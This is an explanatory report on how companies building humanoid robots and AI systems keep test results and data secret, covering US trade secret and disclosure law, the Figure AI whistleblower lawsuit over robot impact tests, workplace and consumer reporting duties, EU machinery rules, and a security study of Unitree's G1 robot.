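# Corporate secrecy in humanlike AI and robotics: what companies conceal and what oversight can reach

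## What a company may keep secret, and from whom

Humanlike AI is a loose term for systems built to act, talk or move like a person. It includes humanoid robots, companion chatbots (programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner) and general-purpose AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build these systems also run most of the tests on them, store the logs and receive the complaints. They therefore hold most of the evidence about what the systems can do and what has gone wrong with them.

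Hardly anyone disputes that a company may keep some information secret. But it may want to keep a fact from its competitors, the public, a regulator or a court, and a right to withhold it from one of them does not imply a right to withhold it from the others. People often miss this distinction when they speak of a company's "right to secrecy" as a single right.

Trade secret law mainly protects a company against competitors. The company can sue a rival that steals its secrets, or a former engineer who takes them to a new employer. It rarely needs a legal right to keep secrets from the public, because in the United States it has no general duty to publish what it knows about its products and can stay quiet until a particular law requires disclosure. But if a statute empowers an agency to demand test records, the company normally can't withhold them because they contain trade secrets. It can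 only dispute what the agency may publish. Courts can also order a company to give secrets to its opponent in a lawsuit, usually under a protective order that limits who may read them, but they don't always do so. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that courts too often defer to automated decisions and refuse criminal defendants the source code of software that helped to convict them.

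### The three elements of a trade secret

The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), reaches almost any kind of business, scientific or engineering information, from formulas and prototypes to procedures and computer code. What narrows it is a set of conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries from the federal appeals court for the western states, breaks them into three:

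1. The information really is secret. Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Suppose the maker of a humanoid robot drives the robot's arm into a force sensor at a range of speeds and records how hard it hits. The readings can meet all three conditions for a trade secret. Nobody outside the company has them, the company keeps them on a restricted server, and a rival could learn a good deal from them about the arm's speed, the stiffness of its joints and the quality of its control software without paying for tests. The same readings show whether the arm can break a bone, so even a careful lawyer could not separate the commercial facts from the safety facts. Because none of the three conditions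 depends on whether the information reveals a danger, a finding that the readings are a trade secret leaves open whether a safety inspector, or a worker who stands beside the robot, ought to see them.

Until 2016, the statute's third condition referred to value that comes from "the public" not knowing the information. Congress then replaced those words with a reference to another person who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using it. A robot maker might want to hide its force readings because customers would cancel their orders if they saw them. That financial interest is real but fits the definition awkwardly, because a customer who cancels an order is not exploiting the company's know-how. A court might read the definition more generously. Still, value that depends on buyers' ignorance is different from value that depends on rivals' ignorance, and companies have an obvious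 reason to treat the two as the same.

Trade secret law forbids only misappropriation, which means getting a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, or disclosing or using a secret obtained that way. The United States Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from "improper means", so a laboratory that buys a robot and measures its arm has not misappropriated a secret. An engineer who changes jobs may take along the skill she developed, but not her old employer's table of readings, even if she has memorized it.

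### Contracts, terms of use and silence

Companies fill these gaps in other ways, including confidentiality agreements, and most of what outsiders cannot find out about AI products probably has little to do with trade secret law. Confidentiality agreements can cover information that would fail all three conditions above, and they work largely through the threat of a lawsuit. Katyal's example is Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles. She counts him among the first, and few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking such agreements. Federal inquiries followed his disclosures. Employees have some legal protection when they report wrongdoing, but they have to be fairly sure of it before relying on it.

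Companies also use terms of use to restrict what outsiders can learn. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, but a company can try to forbid it by contract. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites research by the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy on a clause that bars all ChatGPT users from a wide range of methods for working out how the system operates. Such terms can restrict safety researchers as well as people trying to copy the product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes terms of service that often prohibit research into safety and trustworthiness, so anyone who demonstrates a flaw risks losing access to the product or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour,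 the kind of legal protection for good-faith testing that computer-security researchers already have.

The easiest way for a company to keep information secret is not to publish it. Where no law requires a report, the company need not prove that the information is valuable or secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they publish about their large general-purpose models, gives some idea of how much they leave out. In its 2024 edition, 14 major developers scored on average 34% for openness about training data, 31% for openness about measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Those scores are two years old and measure only publication. A developer with a low score may have excellent safety practices, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

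### What an agency can hold without publishing

Confidential business information is commercial information that a company gives a government body on the understanding that it will not be published. Two federal laws provide most of the legal protection for it. The Trade Secrets Act, in the United States Code's *§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose, without legal authority, what they learn on duty about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, equipment or financial figures. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, has an exception for such information, known as Exemption 4. On its own, the exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. But according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, a legal briefing,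 the exemption and the Trade Secrets Act cover the same information, so an agency may not choose to release what Exemption 4 covers.

The first of Exemption 4's two parts covers trade secrets, a term with a narrower meaning here than in the criminal statute. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, limits the term to secrets directly related to the productive process. In 2001 that court refused trade secret status to information about an airbag's features and performance because it concerned the finished product, not how the manufacturer made it. How hard a robot's arm strikes looks much more like an airbag's performance than like a manufacturing method, though this is only an analogy. But courts sometimes grant trade secret status to information that bears on health. In 2016 a federal judge in New York accepted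 the quantity of menthol in each brand of cigarette as a trade secret.

A company that loses on the first part can still keep the readings from being published under the second, which covers any "commercial or financial information" that is "privileged or confidential". Most disputes are about this wording, and the Supreme Court changed its meaning in 2019 in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. A newspaper had asked how much each American grocery store took in food stamps every year. The government released the names and addresses of some 321,000 retailers but withheld the sums. Under a test from 1974, information was confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm speculative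 and ordered the government to release the sums.

The Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and threw out the harm test. The majority read "confidential" as private or secret, which is what it meant when Congress passed the Act in 1966. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer dissented in part, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. He thought the old test was too strict but wanted to keep some requirement of genuine economic harm, beyond embarrassment to the owner. Without it, he argued, business and government could shut the public out whenever both preferred secrecy.

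Before 2019, an agency that had compelled the robot maker to submit its force readings would have needed evidence that releasing them would cause some harm in order to withhold them. Now the main question is whether companies of this kind keep such readings to themselves, so a company's past secrecy has become part of its legal argument for keeping them secret.

Officials can still limit what companies keep confidential, though much depends on what they decide before the first report arrives. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies that an assurance of privacy may be explicit or implied, and that the Court left open whether the law requires one at all. It adds that if an agency announces beforehand that it will publish what it receives, a company that submits the information can no longer call it confidential. Congress can also authorize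 disclosure by law, since the Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that lack legal authority. There is also some dispute over which safety records count as "commercial". In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that health and safety reports from a nuclear industry institute were commercial, partly because their release could affect the fortunes of the power companies behind it (the full court later replaced the decision on other grounds). In 2023 the same court held that commercial damage from disclosure is not enough by itself, and that the information must be commercial in its own nature.

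None of these rules stops the agency from reading the file. The agency can order a recall or open an investigation based on data that the public will never see.

### Why secrecy has a case

The economic argument for secrecy is that companies will spend less on research if they expect rivals to get the results for free. A company that spends years learning how to make a robot fall without hurting anyone will earn less from that work if a rival can read the answer. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of most secrecy claims, but they take this one seriously. They argue that the protection has natural limits, because rivals may discover the same thing independently or take the product apart. For ordinary industrial inventions, the time this takes roughly matches the investment behind the secret.

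Secrecy about the most capable AI models can protect the public as well as the owner. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone who copies them has the model. Bommasani and colleagues treat protecting the weights from theft, by insiders or outsiders, as a clear priority, and would like companies to publish how they do it. Some technical details are also hazardous to publish. A trick for getting past one chatbot's safeguards often works on other companies' chatbots, so a researcher who publishes it before the makers have had time to respond may expose people who never used the first chatbot.

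Privacy is another reason for secrecy. A companion chatbot's logs may contain things that a user has told nobody else, and most users would want the company to refuse to publish them. Confidentiality can also help overseers learn more. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, on the theory that people report more freely when a report will not be used to shame them. The majority in Argus Leader similarly reasoned that companies may cooperate more readily with a government that keeps their information confidential.

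### Why it is not enough

People cannot judge a risk that is hidden from them. A warehouse that buys a humanoid robot will know within weeks how many boxes it moves in an hour, but will learn how hard its arm hits a person at full speed only if somebody gets hit. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot assess even after using them, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that the usual defence of trade secrets fails for such products. That defence is that secrecy lets a company profit from a better product, but if buyers cannot recognise it, secrecy may just as well protect the profits of a worse one. The workers beside the robot are in a weaker position than the buyer because they did not choose it, and a regulator who has never seen the test results may not know that there is anything to ask for.

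Bommasani and colleagues take their main historical warning from tobacco. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the risks of smoking, while they privately funded research that confirmed those risks. Litigation eventually forced them to disclose the evidence, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The case shows that companies can keep the answer to a public question in their files for decades while the public debates it, but it is not evidence that any particular robot or chatbot company has found something alarming.

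Companies can also claim trade secrecy for information that does not qualify. Cofone and Strandburg cite earlier work by Charles Tait Graves and Katyal on how companies learn that claiming trade secrecy can stall demands for embarrassing material. Outsiders can hardly contest the claim without seeing the information, so the company in effect decides what qualifies until an agency or a court makes it prove the claim. If a system makes strikingly more mistakes in one direction, or about one group of people, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the company must disclose more unless it can show why it should not.

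They write about software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and their argument applies more strongly to some kinds of humanlike AI than to others. They worry that rivals can almost never reverse-engineer a system whose workings stay on its owner's premises, which removes the natural limit on secrecy. A humanoid robot is easier to examine, since anyone with the money can buy one and open it up. Outsiders can learn much less from a chatbot that runs on the company's servers. Outsiders cannot examine an agent that a company uses only internally, so the case for some duty of disclosure is strongest there.

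### Disclosure without a trade-off

Much of this dispute assumes that every gain in openness costs something in security, privacy or competitive advantage. Bommasani and colleagues deny it. In their view the AI industry is young enough, and its habits unsettled enough, that it has not reached what economists call the Pareto frontier, the point beyond which more of one good thing must mean less of another. They take the objections one at a time. Most of the information that they want published contains no personal data. A company can describe a type of risk in general terms, especially one already demonstrated in other models, and tell those who can fix a specific weakness about it before anyone else. What competitors already know costs little to publish. Companies have already produced much of the material for their own use, which keeps down the expense of reporting it. (Constitutional limits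 on compelled speech are a separate problem.)

They offer this as a judgement about an immature industry, without measuring what companies would lose by disclosing. Their judgement is persuasive for facts such as whether a company tests its product before release, what dangers it tests for and who can stop a launch, because a rival would gain very little from knowing them. The robot's force readings are a harder case because they are new to rivals and bear directly on safety. Bommasani and colleagues suggest disclosing such sensitive commercial information to the government, provided the government can keep it secure. That would inform the regulator but, given what Exemption 4 has meant since 2019, could easily leave the worker beside the robot no better informed.

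Partial disclosure might work better. Cofone and Strandburg favour rules that vary with the audience, the type of information and the time that has passed. A robot maker could publish the maximum force its arm exerts on a person, alongside the level at which injury becomes likely, and withhold the detailed curves that could teach a competitor something about the design.

### How outsiders find out

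When a company does not volunteer the information, outsiders have six main channels for getting at it:

- Leaks and insiders, who can reveal things that nobody outside knew to ask about. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal are the chief obstacles.
- Technical inspection of a product by researchers who buy it or use it. They need something to inspect, and terms of use that do not frighten them off.
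- Mandatory reports, which a company must file after a defined kind of event. Much depends on the definition, and on compliance: Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that even compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines is patchy.
- Regulators' demands for particular records. An agency can go further than any researcher, but it has to know what to ask for, and it may be unable to publish what it gets.
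- Lawsuits, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence during the stage called discovery. Someone first has to bring a claim, and a settlement can end the case before the evidence comes out in open court.
- Invited evaluators, outside specialists whom a company admits to test its systems or read its records. They may see more than anyone else on this list, on terms that the company has usually had a hand in writing.

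## Figure AI: a humanoid robot's safety tests and the engineer who was dismissed

The public knows about one set of force tests on a real humanoid robot because the engineer who says he ran them lost his job and sued. Robert Gruendel headed product safety at Figure AI, a Silicon Valley company that builds humanoid robots. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The complaint is his own account of the dispute, and Figure denies the allegations.

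According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure AI had raised $675 million in February 2024 from backers including Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, and forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots would be working in factories and homes by 2029. Investors valued the company at $39 billion by the time of the lawsuit.

Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, has the fullest chronology. Figure offered Gruendel the job in August 2024, and he formally started on 7 October. He received a favourable review on 29 July 2025, and Figure dismissed him five weeks later, on 2 September.

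### What Gruendel says he found

Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, which quotes the complaint at length, adds that the only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved Gruendel's plan to fix this. But Gruendel says they also told him they disliked written product requirements, and that he replied this was abnormal in machinery safety.

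By Gruendel's account, his influence then shrank. His regular safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly, according to McCormack Law Firm's *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation*, a summary by lawyers not involved in the case. Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a detailed plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock did not attend. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer.

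Gruendel alleges that people were working close to the robots without the necessary barriers or training and without reliable emergency-stop controls. A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. Kalil lists another incident in which a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel pressed for an emergency-stop button and says Figure cooperated for a while, then largely abandoned the work. He also says the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer did not like how it looked.

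### The impact test

DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025) dates the test behind the most serious allegation to 28 July 2025, the day before the favourable review. Gruendel measured how hard a Figure 02, the company's model at the time, could hit. He says it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force at which people start to feel pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

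According to DigiconAsia, the pain threshold comes from ISO/TS 15066, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specification that limits how hard a robot may touch each body part of someone working beside it. DigiconAsia puts the force needed to fracture a skull at 890 newtons. The two comparisons are at least consistent with each other, since ISO/TS 15066 allows at most 130 newtons on the forehead, and twenty times that is 2,600 newtons, nearly three times 890.

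How dangerous this makes the robot depends on details that are not public. A sensor bolted to a rigid frame registers a higher peak force than a head that is free to recoil. The force needed to break a bone also varies considerably with the bone and the size of the surface that hits it, so a single number for the skull is rough. Figure might argue that its software would prevent a robot in a customer's home from ever moving that fast. Gruendel would presumably reply that the robot punched the refrigerator because of a malfunction.

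He says that after the test he sent Adcock a message warning that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury" and again got no reply. He then told Edelberg that the company should move staff away from the robots immediately.

### Figure's account, and the case since

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that Figure attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction. He also says he was fired by the vice president who had told him about a $10,000 raise in July.

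Figure's two explanations for the dismissal don't fit together well, although employers often give a vague reason to soften the news. The July review, which praised Gruendel's "continued growth and impact", is harder for the company to explain. Figure can cite a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025, noted by Kalil, in which Gruendel wrote that the company's approach to product development consistently put the highest risks first. But the post is weak evidence, because it was about the robot's battery and few people criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

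All three of Gruendel's legal claims concern his dismissal. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the law firm DDG, lists two under California's Labor Code and one under the common-law rule against firing people for upholding public policy. One of the Labor Code sections presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, and Figure would have to rebut that presumption. A jury could decide why Gruendel lost his job without deciding whether the robot is safe. He might win even if his belief was mistaken, as long as it was reasonable. If the jury finds that Figure dismissed him for his performance, the company might win even if his measurements were right.

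No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling, a settlement or a trial date by early October 2026. The federal docket, which anyone can read for a small fee, may contain procedural orders that no reporter has written about. If the case reaches discovery, Gruendel's lawyers can ask for the test records, the internal messages and every version of the safety plan, though a protective order or an early settlement could keep them from the public.

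### Investors, employees and future buyers

News coverage tends to run the alleged concealment together, but investors, employees and future buyers were each missing something different.

Gruendel says he prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, who liked it. Thubron reports that the company "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed. Gruendel says he had warned executives that weakening it could look fraudulent. The executives misled the investors if they presented a plan they already meant to drop, but they may have broken no law if they changed their minds afterwards, since start-ups often revise their plans. In most accounts, the cuts came after the investors had committed their money, which is compatible with either possibility. No investor is a party to the lawsuit. Federal securities law also forbids fraud in private fundraising,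 but a private company files very little with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would normally need a tip to look into a matter like this.

Figure's employees could see the robots, and some of them must have seen the refrigerator. According to the complaint, they lacked the force readings and any record of near misses. Someone on one shift would have had no way of knowing that a robot had kicked out at a colleague on another. Much of this is a failure to collect information rather than an effort to hide it, but the result can be the same, because an inspector or a court cannot order a company to hand over a log it never kept. Figure has not answered this allegation in detail, and its executives may say that a small engineering team shares such news faster by talking than by filling in forms.

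Future buyers had the least information to judge the robots by. Adcock announced early in 2025 that Figure was speeding up its move into homes. Gruendel says that the robots could not then reliably detect a nearby person and had not completed the safety certification for working fully on their own. Most people had seen the robots only in the company's demonstration videos. Figure wasn't yet selling the robot to households, so anyone who felt misled by the videos had no purchase to sue over.

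### What the workplace safety agency must hear about

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a regulator saw the July readings. The workplace safety agency would have been the most likely to see them, because the people near the robots were employees.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospitalization within 24 hours. Private employers in California, such as Figure, are covered instead by Cal/OSHA, a state agency that operates with federal approval. Cal/OSHA also requires employers to report serious permanent disfigurement, and it generally gives them eight hours to report any of these injuries or a death. Most employers with more than ten staff, outside certain low-hazard industries, must also keep a log of less serious injuries,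 such as those that need more than first aid or keep someone off work.

These rules require employers to report or log only actual injuries and illnesses. If the robot had hit the employee and put him in hospital, Figure would have had to contact Cal/OSHA within hours. Because it hit the refrigerator instead, the company had nothing to report or log. The impact test was even further outside the rules, since the robot hit only a sensor.

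OSHA encourages employers to investigate near misses but does not require reports unless someone is injured, and there are sensible reasons for this. Anyone can verify a hospital admission, but two supervisors may disagree about whether a swinging arm was a near miss, and an employer who had to report every near miss might deliberately overlook some. The policy works reasonably well for forklifts and presses, whose dangers are well known because they have injured so many people over the decades, but it works badly for new machines. A few hundred humanoids could go for years without hurting anyone and still be capable of killing someone, and OSHA would receive no reports about them in that time. Makers of driverless cars have to report certain crashes to a federal agency, but makers of humanoids have no equivalent duty.

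Cal/OSHA could have learned more by inspecting. It can visit a workplace after an employee complains, and ask for records. It keeps the employee's name confidential. California also requires nearly every employer to have a written injury prevention program with procedures for identifying and correcting hazards. An inspector who asked for Figure's program in October 2024 would soon have found out whether Gruendel's description of the company was accurate. But someone would have had to complain to the agency first, and the warnings the press describes all went to Gruendel's superiors.

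An inspector who saw the force readings would then have had to decide which rule Figure had broken. OSHA has no robot-specific standard. It relies on machine-guarding rules and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Gruendel's warnings would have been strong evidence that Figure recognised the hazard. Even then, the readings might have stayed confidential as trade secrets.

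### When the consumer agency must hear about a hazard

Once a company sells a humanoid for home use, another federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, has authority over the robot. The commission can seek recalls and fine companies, but it does not approve products before sale and has no safety rule for humanoid robots. For a new kind of product, it depends heavily on what the maker reports.

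Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act creates that duty. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Commission immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks an applicable safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information meets this test can investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days.

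Unlike the workplace rules, section 15(b) can require a company to report a hazard before anyone is injured. Under the regulations, companies should consider engineering and production data as well as complaints and lawsuits, so an in-house impact test can be enough to trigger the duty. But the duty covers only consumer products that a company has distributed in commerce. In July 2025 it almost certainly did not yet apply to the robot that Gruendel tested, which was in the company's own workplace and not on sale to households. A free home trial would be less clear-cut, because the Act defines distribution to include introducing a product into commerce as well as selling it.

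If Figure later sold households a robot with the same arm, it would still have Gruendel's readings in its files and would have to consider whether they pointed to a defect. Under the Commission's regulations, a knife's blade isn't a defect even though it can injure someone badly, because a knife has to be sharp to work. Figure could similarly argue that a useful robot has to be strong. But a robot doesn't need to hit with more than 1,780 newtons to fold laundry, and if the software that limits its force can fail, that failure looks much more like a defect than a knife's sharpness does. Figure would make this judgement first, in private, and companies sometimes make it late. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly because the Commission accused it of failing to report promptly that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath.

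Buyers may not hear about a report even when the company files one on time. Section 6(b) of the same Act restricts what the Commission may publish about an identifiable manufacturer. Before publishing, the Commission must normally give the company at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release fair. If the company objects and the Commission still plans to publish, the Commission must notify it again, which leaves time to ask a court to stop the release. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that these safeguards also apply to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

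Section 15(b) reports have even stronger protection. The Commission generally cannot publish one unless it has begun formal proceedings over the product, accepted a written settlement such as a recall plan, obtained the company's consent, or found that public health and safety require disclosure sooner. Congress wanted to protect companies from false alarms, but as a result, a family may go on using a robot while its maker and the Commission negotiate over a hazard that both know about. Consumers can post their own reports of harm on SaferProducts.gov, a public database that is exempt from most of these restrictions, but they can only describe what happened to them.

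### Safety standards for humanoids

Regulators and courts often judge a machine by the industry's technical standards, and those for humanoids are incomplete. In 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, which includes much of ISO/TS 15066. The new edition works best for arms on a fixed base. The usual response to danger is to stop the robot and cut power to its motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. The emergency-stop button that Gruendel wanted is therefore harder to engineer than it sounds. Executives could have had honest doubts about how to build one, but that would be a poor reason to give up the work.

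ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still being drafted in 2025 and had not been published by the start of 2026. It applies only to industrial robots, so even the finished standard will not cover humanoids that work in homes. The closest ISO standard for homes is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. North America also has UL 3300, which covers service, education and entertainment robots. A company can test a home humanoid against either standard, but neither addresses balance as well as a dedicated standard might.

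These standards are voluntary in the United States unless a law or a contract makes them binding. They also do little to increase disclosure, because a company can have a laboratory test its robot against a standard and publish the certificate without the measurements. A buyer may not know that a certificate for the battery does not cover the arms.

### The European Union from January 2027

The European Union will require more before a sale from 20 January 2027, when its Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a robot in the EU, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design them out or guard against them as far as possible, and tell users about those that remain. The regulation expressly covers machines that share a space with people and machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. If a machine-learning system whose behaviour can change performs a safety function,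 such as stopping a robot's arm when a person comes near, an independent body must assess that system. For most other machinery, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.

The manufacturer must also compile a technical file with the risk assessment and test results, keep it for ten years, and give it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. For a self-learning or autonomous machine, the manufacturer must make sure that data on the safety system's decisions are recorded and kept for a year. If it has reason to believe that a robot it has sold presents a risk, it must inform the authorities immediately. If these rules had applied to the Figure 02 and Figure had wanted to sell it in Europe, an inspector could have asked how the company assessed the danger of a blow to the head and compared the answer with its test results.

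But the file does not have to be public, and the duties apply to products that a company puts on the market or into service. The regulation exempts machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so if a prototype struck a refrigerator in a European laboratory, the machinery authorities might not learn of it. It also excludes household appliances that already come under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. Legislators had products like washing machines in mind, not humanoids that can walk around and lift heavy boxes, but a manufacturer might try to avoid the heavier duties by arguing that its housekeeping robot is a household appliance.

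## Unitree: what researchers found by inspecting a humanoid robot

Hardly anyone outside Figure and its commercial customers could get a Figure 02, so outsiders could not repeat Gruendel's test to check his readings. Unitree Robotics, a manufacturer in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, sells its humanoids much more freely. Unitree (2026) says it shipped more than 5,500 of them in 2025. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, a trade-site article, puts the base price of the company's G1 model at about $13,500. Many owners of Unitree's humanoids know how to take a robot apart. The same article cites a report that 74% of the company's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutes and individual developers.

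The most detailed study of the G1 is *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics, examined a G1 that the company owned. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) summarises that study and adds a security flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found independently.

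### Inside the G1

Mayoral-Vilches opened the robot's chest, identified the chips on its main circuit board and copied its files to see which programs run at startup. Unitree had encrypted the configuration files in two layers. He broke the outer layer, which used the same key on every G1. More than 500 attempts to break the inner layer failed; its encryption depends partly on each robot's hardware. He did not publish how he first got into the system.

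The robot also encrypts what it sends over the internet. Someone watching the network can see where the messages go and how big they are, but cannot read them, so Mayoral-Vilches recorded them inside the robot, before encryption, for ten minutes on 9 September 2025.

Mayoral-Vilches found status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each, covering the battery's voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the position and temperature of its joints, the programs it was running and the load on its processor. The robot was set to report every 300 seconds. It connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches places both servers in China.

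He found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out. The robot also had no light or sound to show that it was recording or transmitting. An owner would not have known about the reports unless a sales contract or some other document mentioned them. A manufacturer may have good reasons to collect this kind of data, such as catching a failing battery early, but Unitree could easily have explained them to owners.

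### Did the robot send sound and pictures?

The study's abstract lists audio and visual data among the things the G1 transmits, but the sample message in the study contains neither. In the companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches and his two co-authors concede that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that either left the robot. If the robot does transmit sound or pictures, that is far more serious than reporting its battery level.

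He did establish that the robot could probably send them. One program listened to the microphones continuously, the camera produced a video stream, and Unitree had installed software for streaming video to the cloud.

The amount of data is also evidence against continuous video. In ten minutes the robot sent 27,301 bytes to the second server and 187,378 to the main one. The latter is about 2,500 bits a second, far too little for video and less than an ordinary phone call uses. The study also gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the main server connection, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, some 400 times the counted total. Perhaps the higher figure describes short bursts. One status report every 300 seconds would account for less than a tenth of the 187,378 bytes, so most of the traffic has some other explanation, possibly the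 overhead of keeping a connection open. The robot's conversation feature also used a third server, so these counts do not rule out speech being sent there.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes that Unitree violated European and Californian privacy law. Those laws protect personal data, and a joint's temperature is not obviously personal, so much of his legal argument depends on the recordings he could not confirm. He also has a commercial interest, since the study recommends the kind of AI security software that Alias Robotics develops. Its talk of "trojan horses" and espionage goes well beyond what he measured. But he gave the G1's security a B+ overall and called it probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot.

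### Unitree's answer and later tests

The researchers say they reported their findings to Unitree before publishing. Unitree responded publicly to the security concerns on 29 September 2025, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the company said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and promised updates soon. In the same article, Mayoral-Vilches complained that Unitree had ignored earlier reports and repeated attempts to contact it.

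Unitree had defended itself in more detail that spring over another robot, the Go1 robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor, or hidden way in, in the robot that let anyone spy on customers. In a statement carried by the website TechBullion, Unitree said the service behind it existed only to demonstrate remote control, the Go1 was offline by default and the company took no user data without permission. It had shut the service down on 29 March 2025.

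According to the same statement, the servers that update Unitree's overseas robots were not in mainland China. This seems to conflict with the G1 study, because one of the two programs that Mayoral-Vilches saw connecting to servers in China handles updates. But the robot's settings listed one server address for China and another for everywhere else. A network address is also an imperfect guide to a computer's location, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

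Other sources support Makris and Finisterre's finding of a Bluetooth flaw that could let someone nearby take control of a robot. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 and lists the G1 among four affected models. In August 2026 another researcher reported further weaknesses in how the G1 and Unitree's cloud service control access to a robot, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. These findings concern who can break into the robot, rather than what data it transmits. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten-minute recording, so the evidence about the G1's transmissions still comes from one robot on one day.

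### What the law allows

American trade secret law permits reverse engineering, so Mayoral-Vilches would not have needed Unitree's permission to study the robot. The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also lets people take apart a lawfully acquired product to learn its secrets, unless a valid contract forbids it.

American courts have upheld such contracts too. In 2003 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, enforced a software licence that barred reverse engineering. A robot maker could put a similar clause in the terms that buyers accept when they set up the robot's app.

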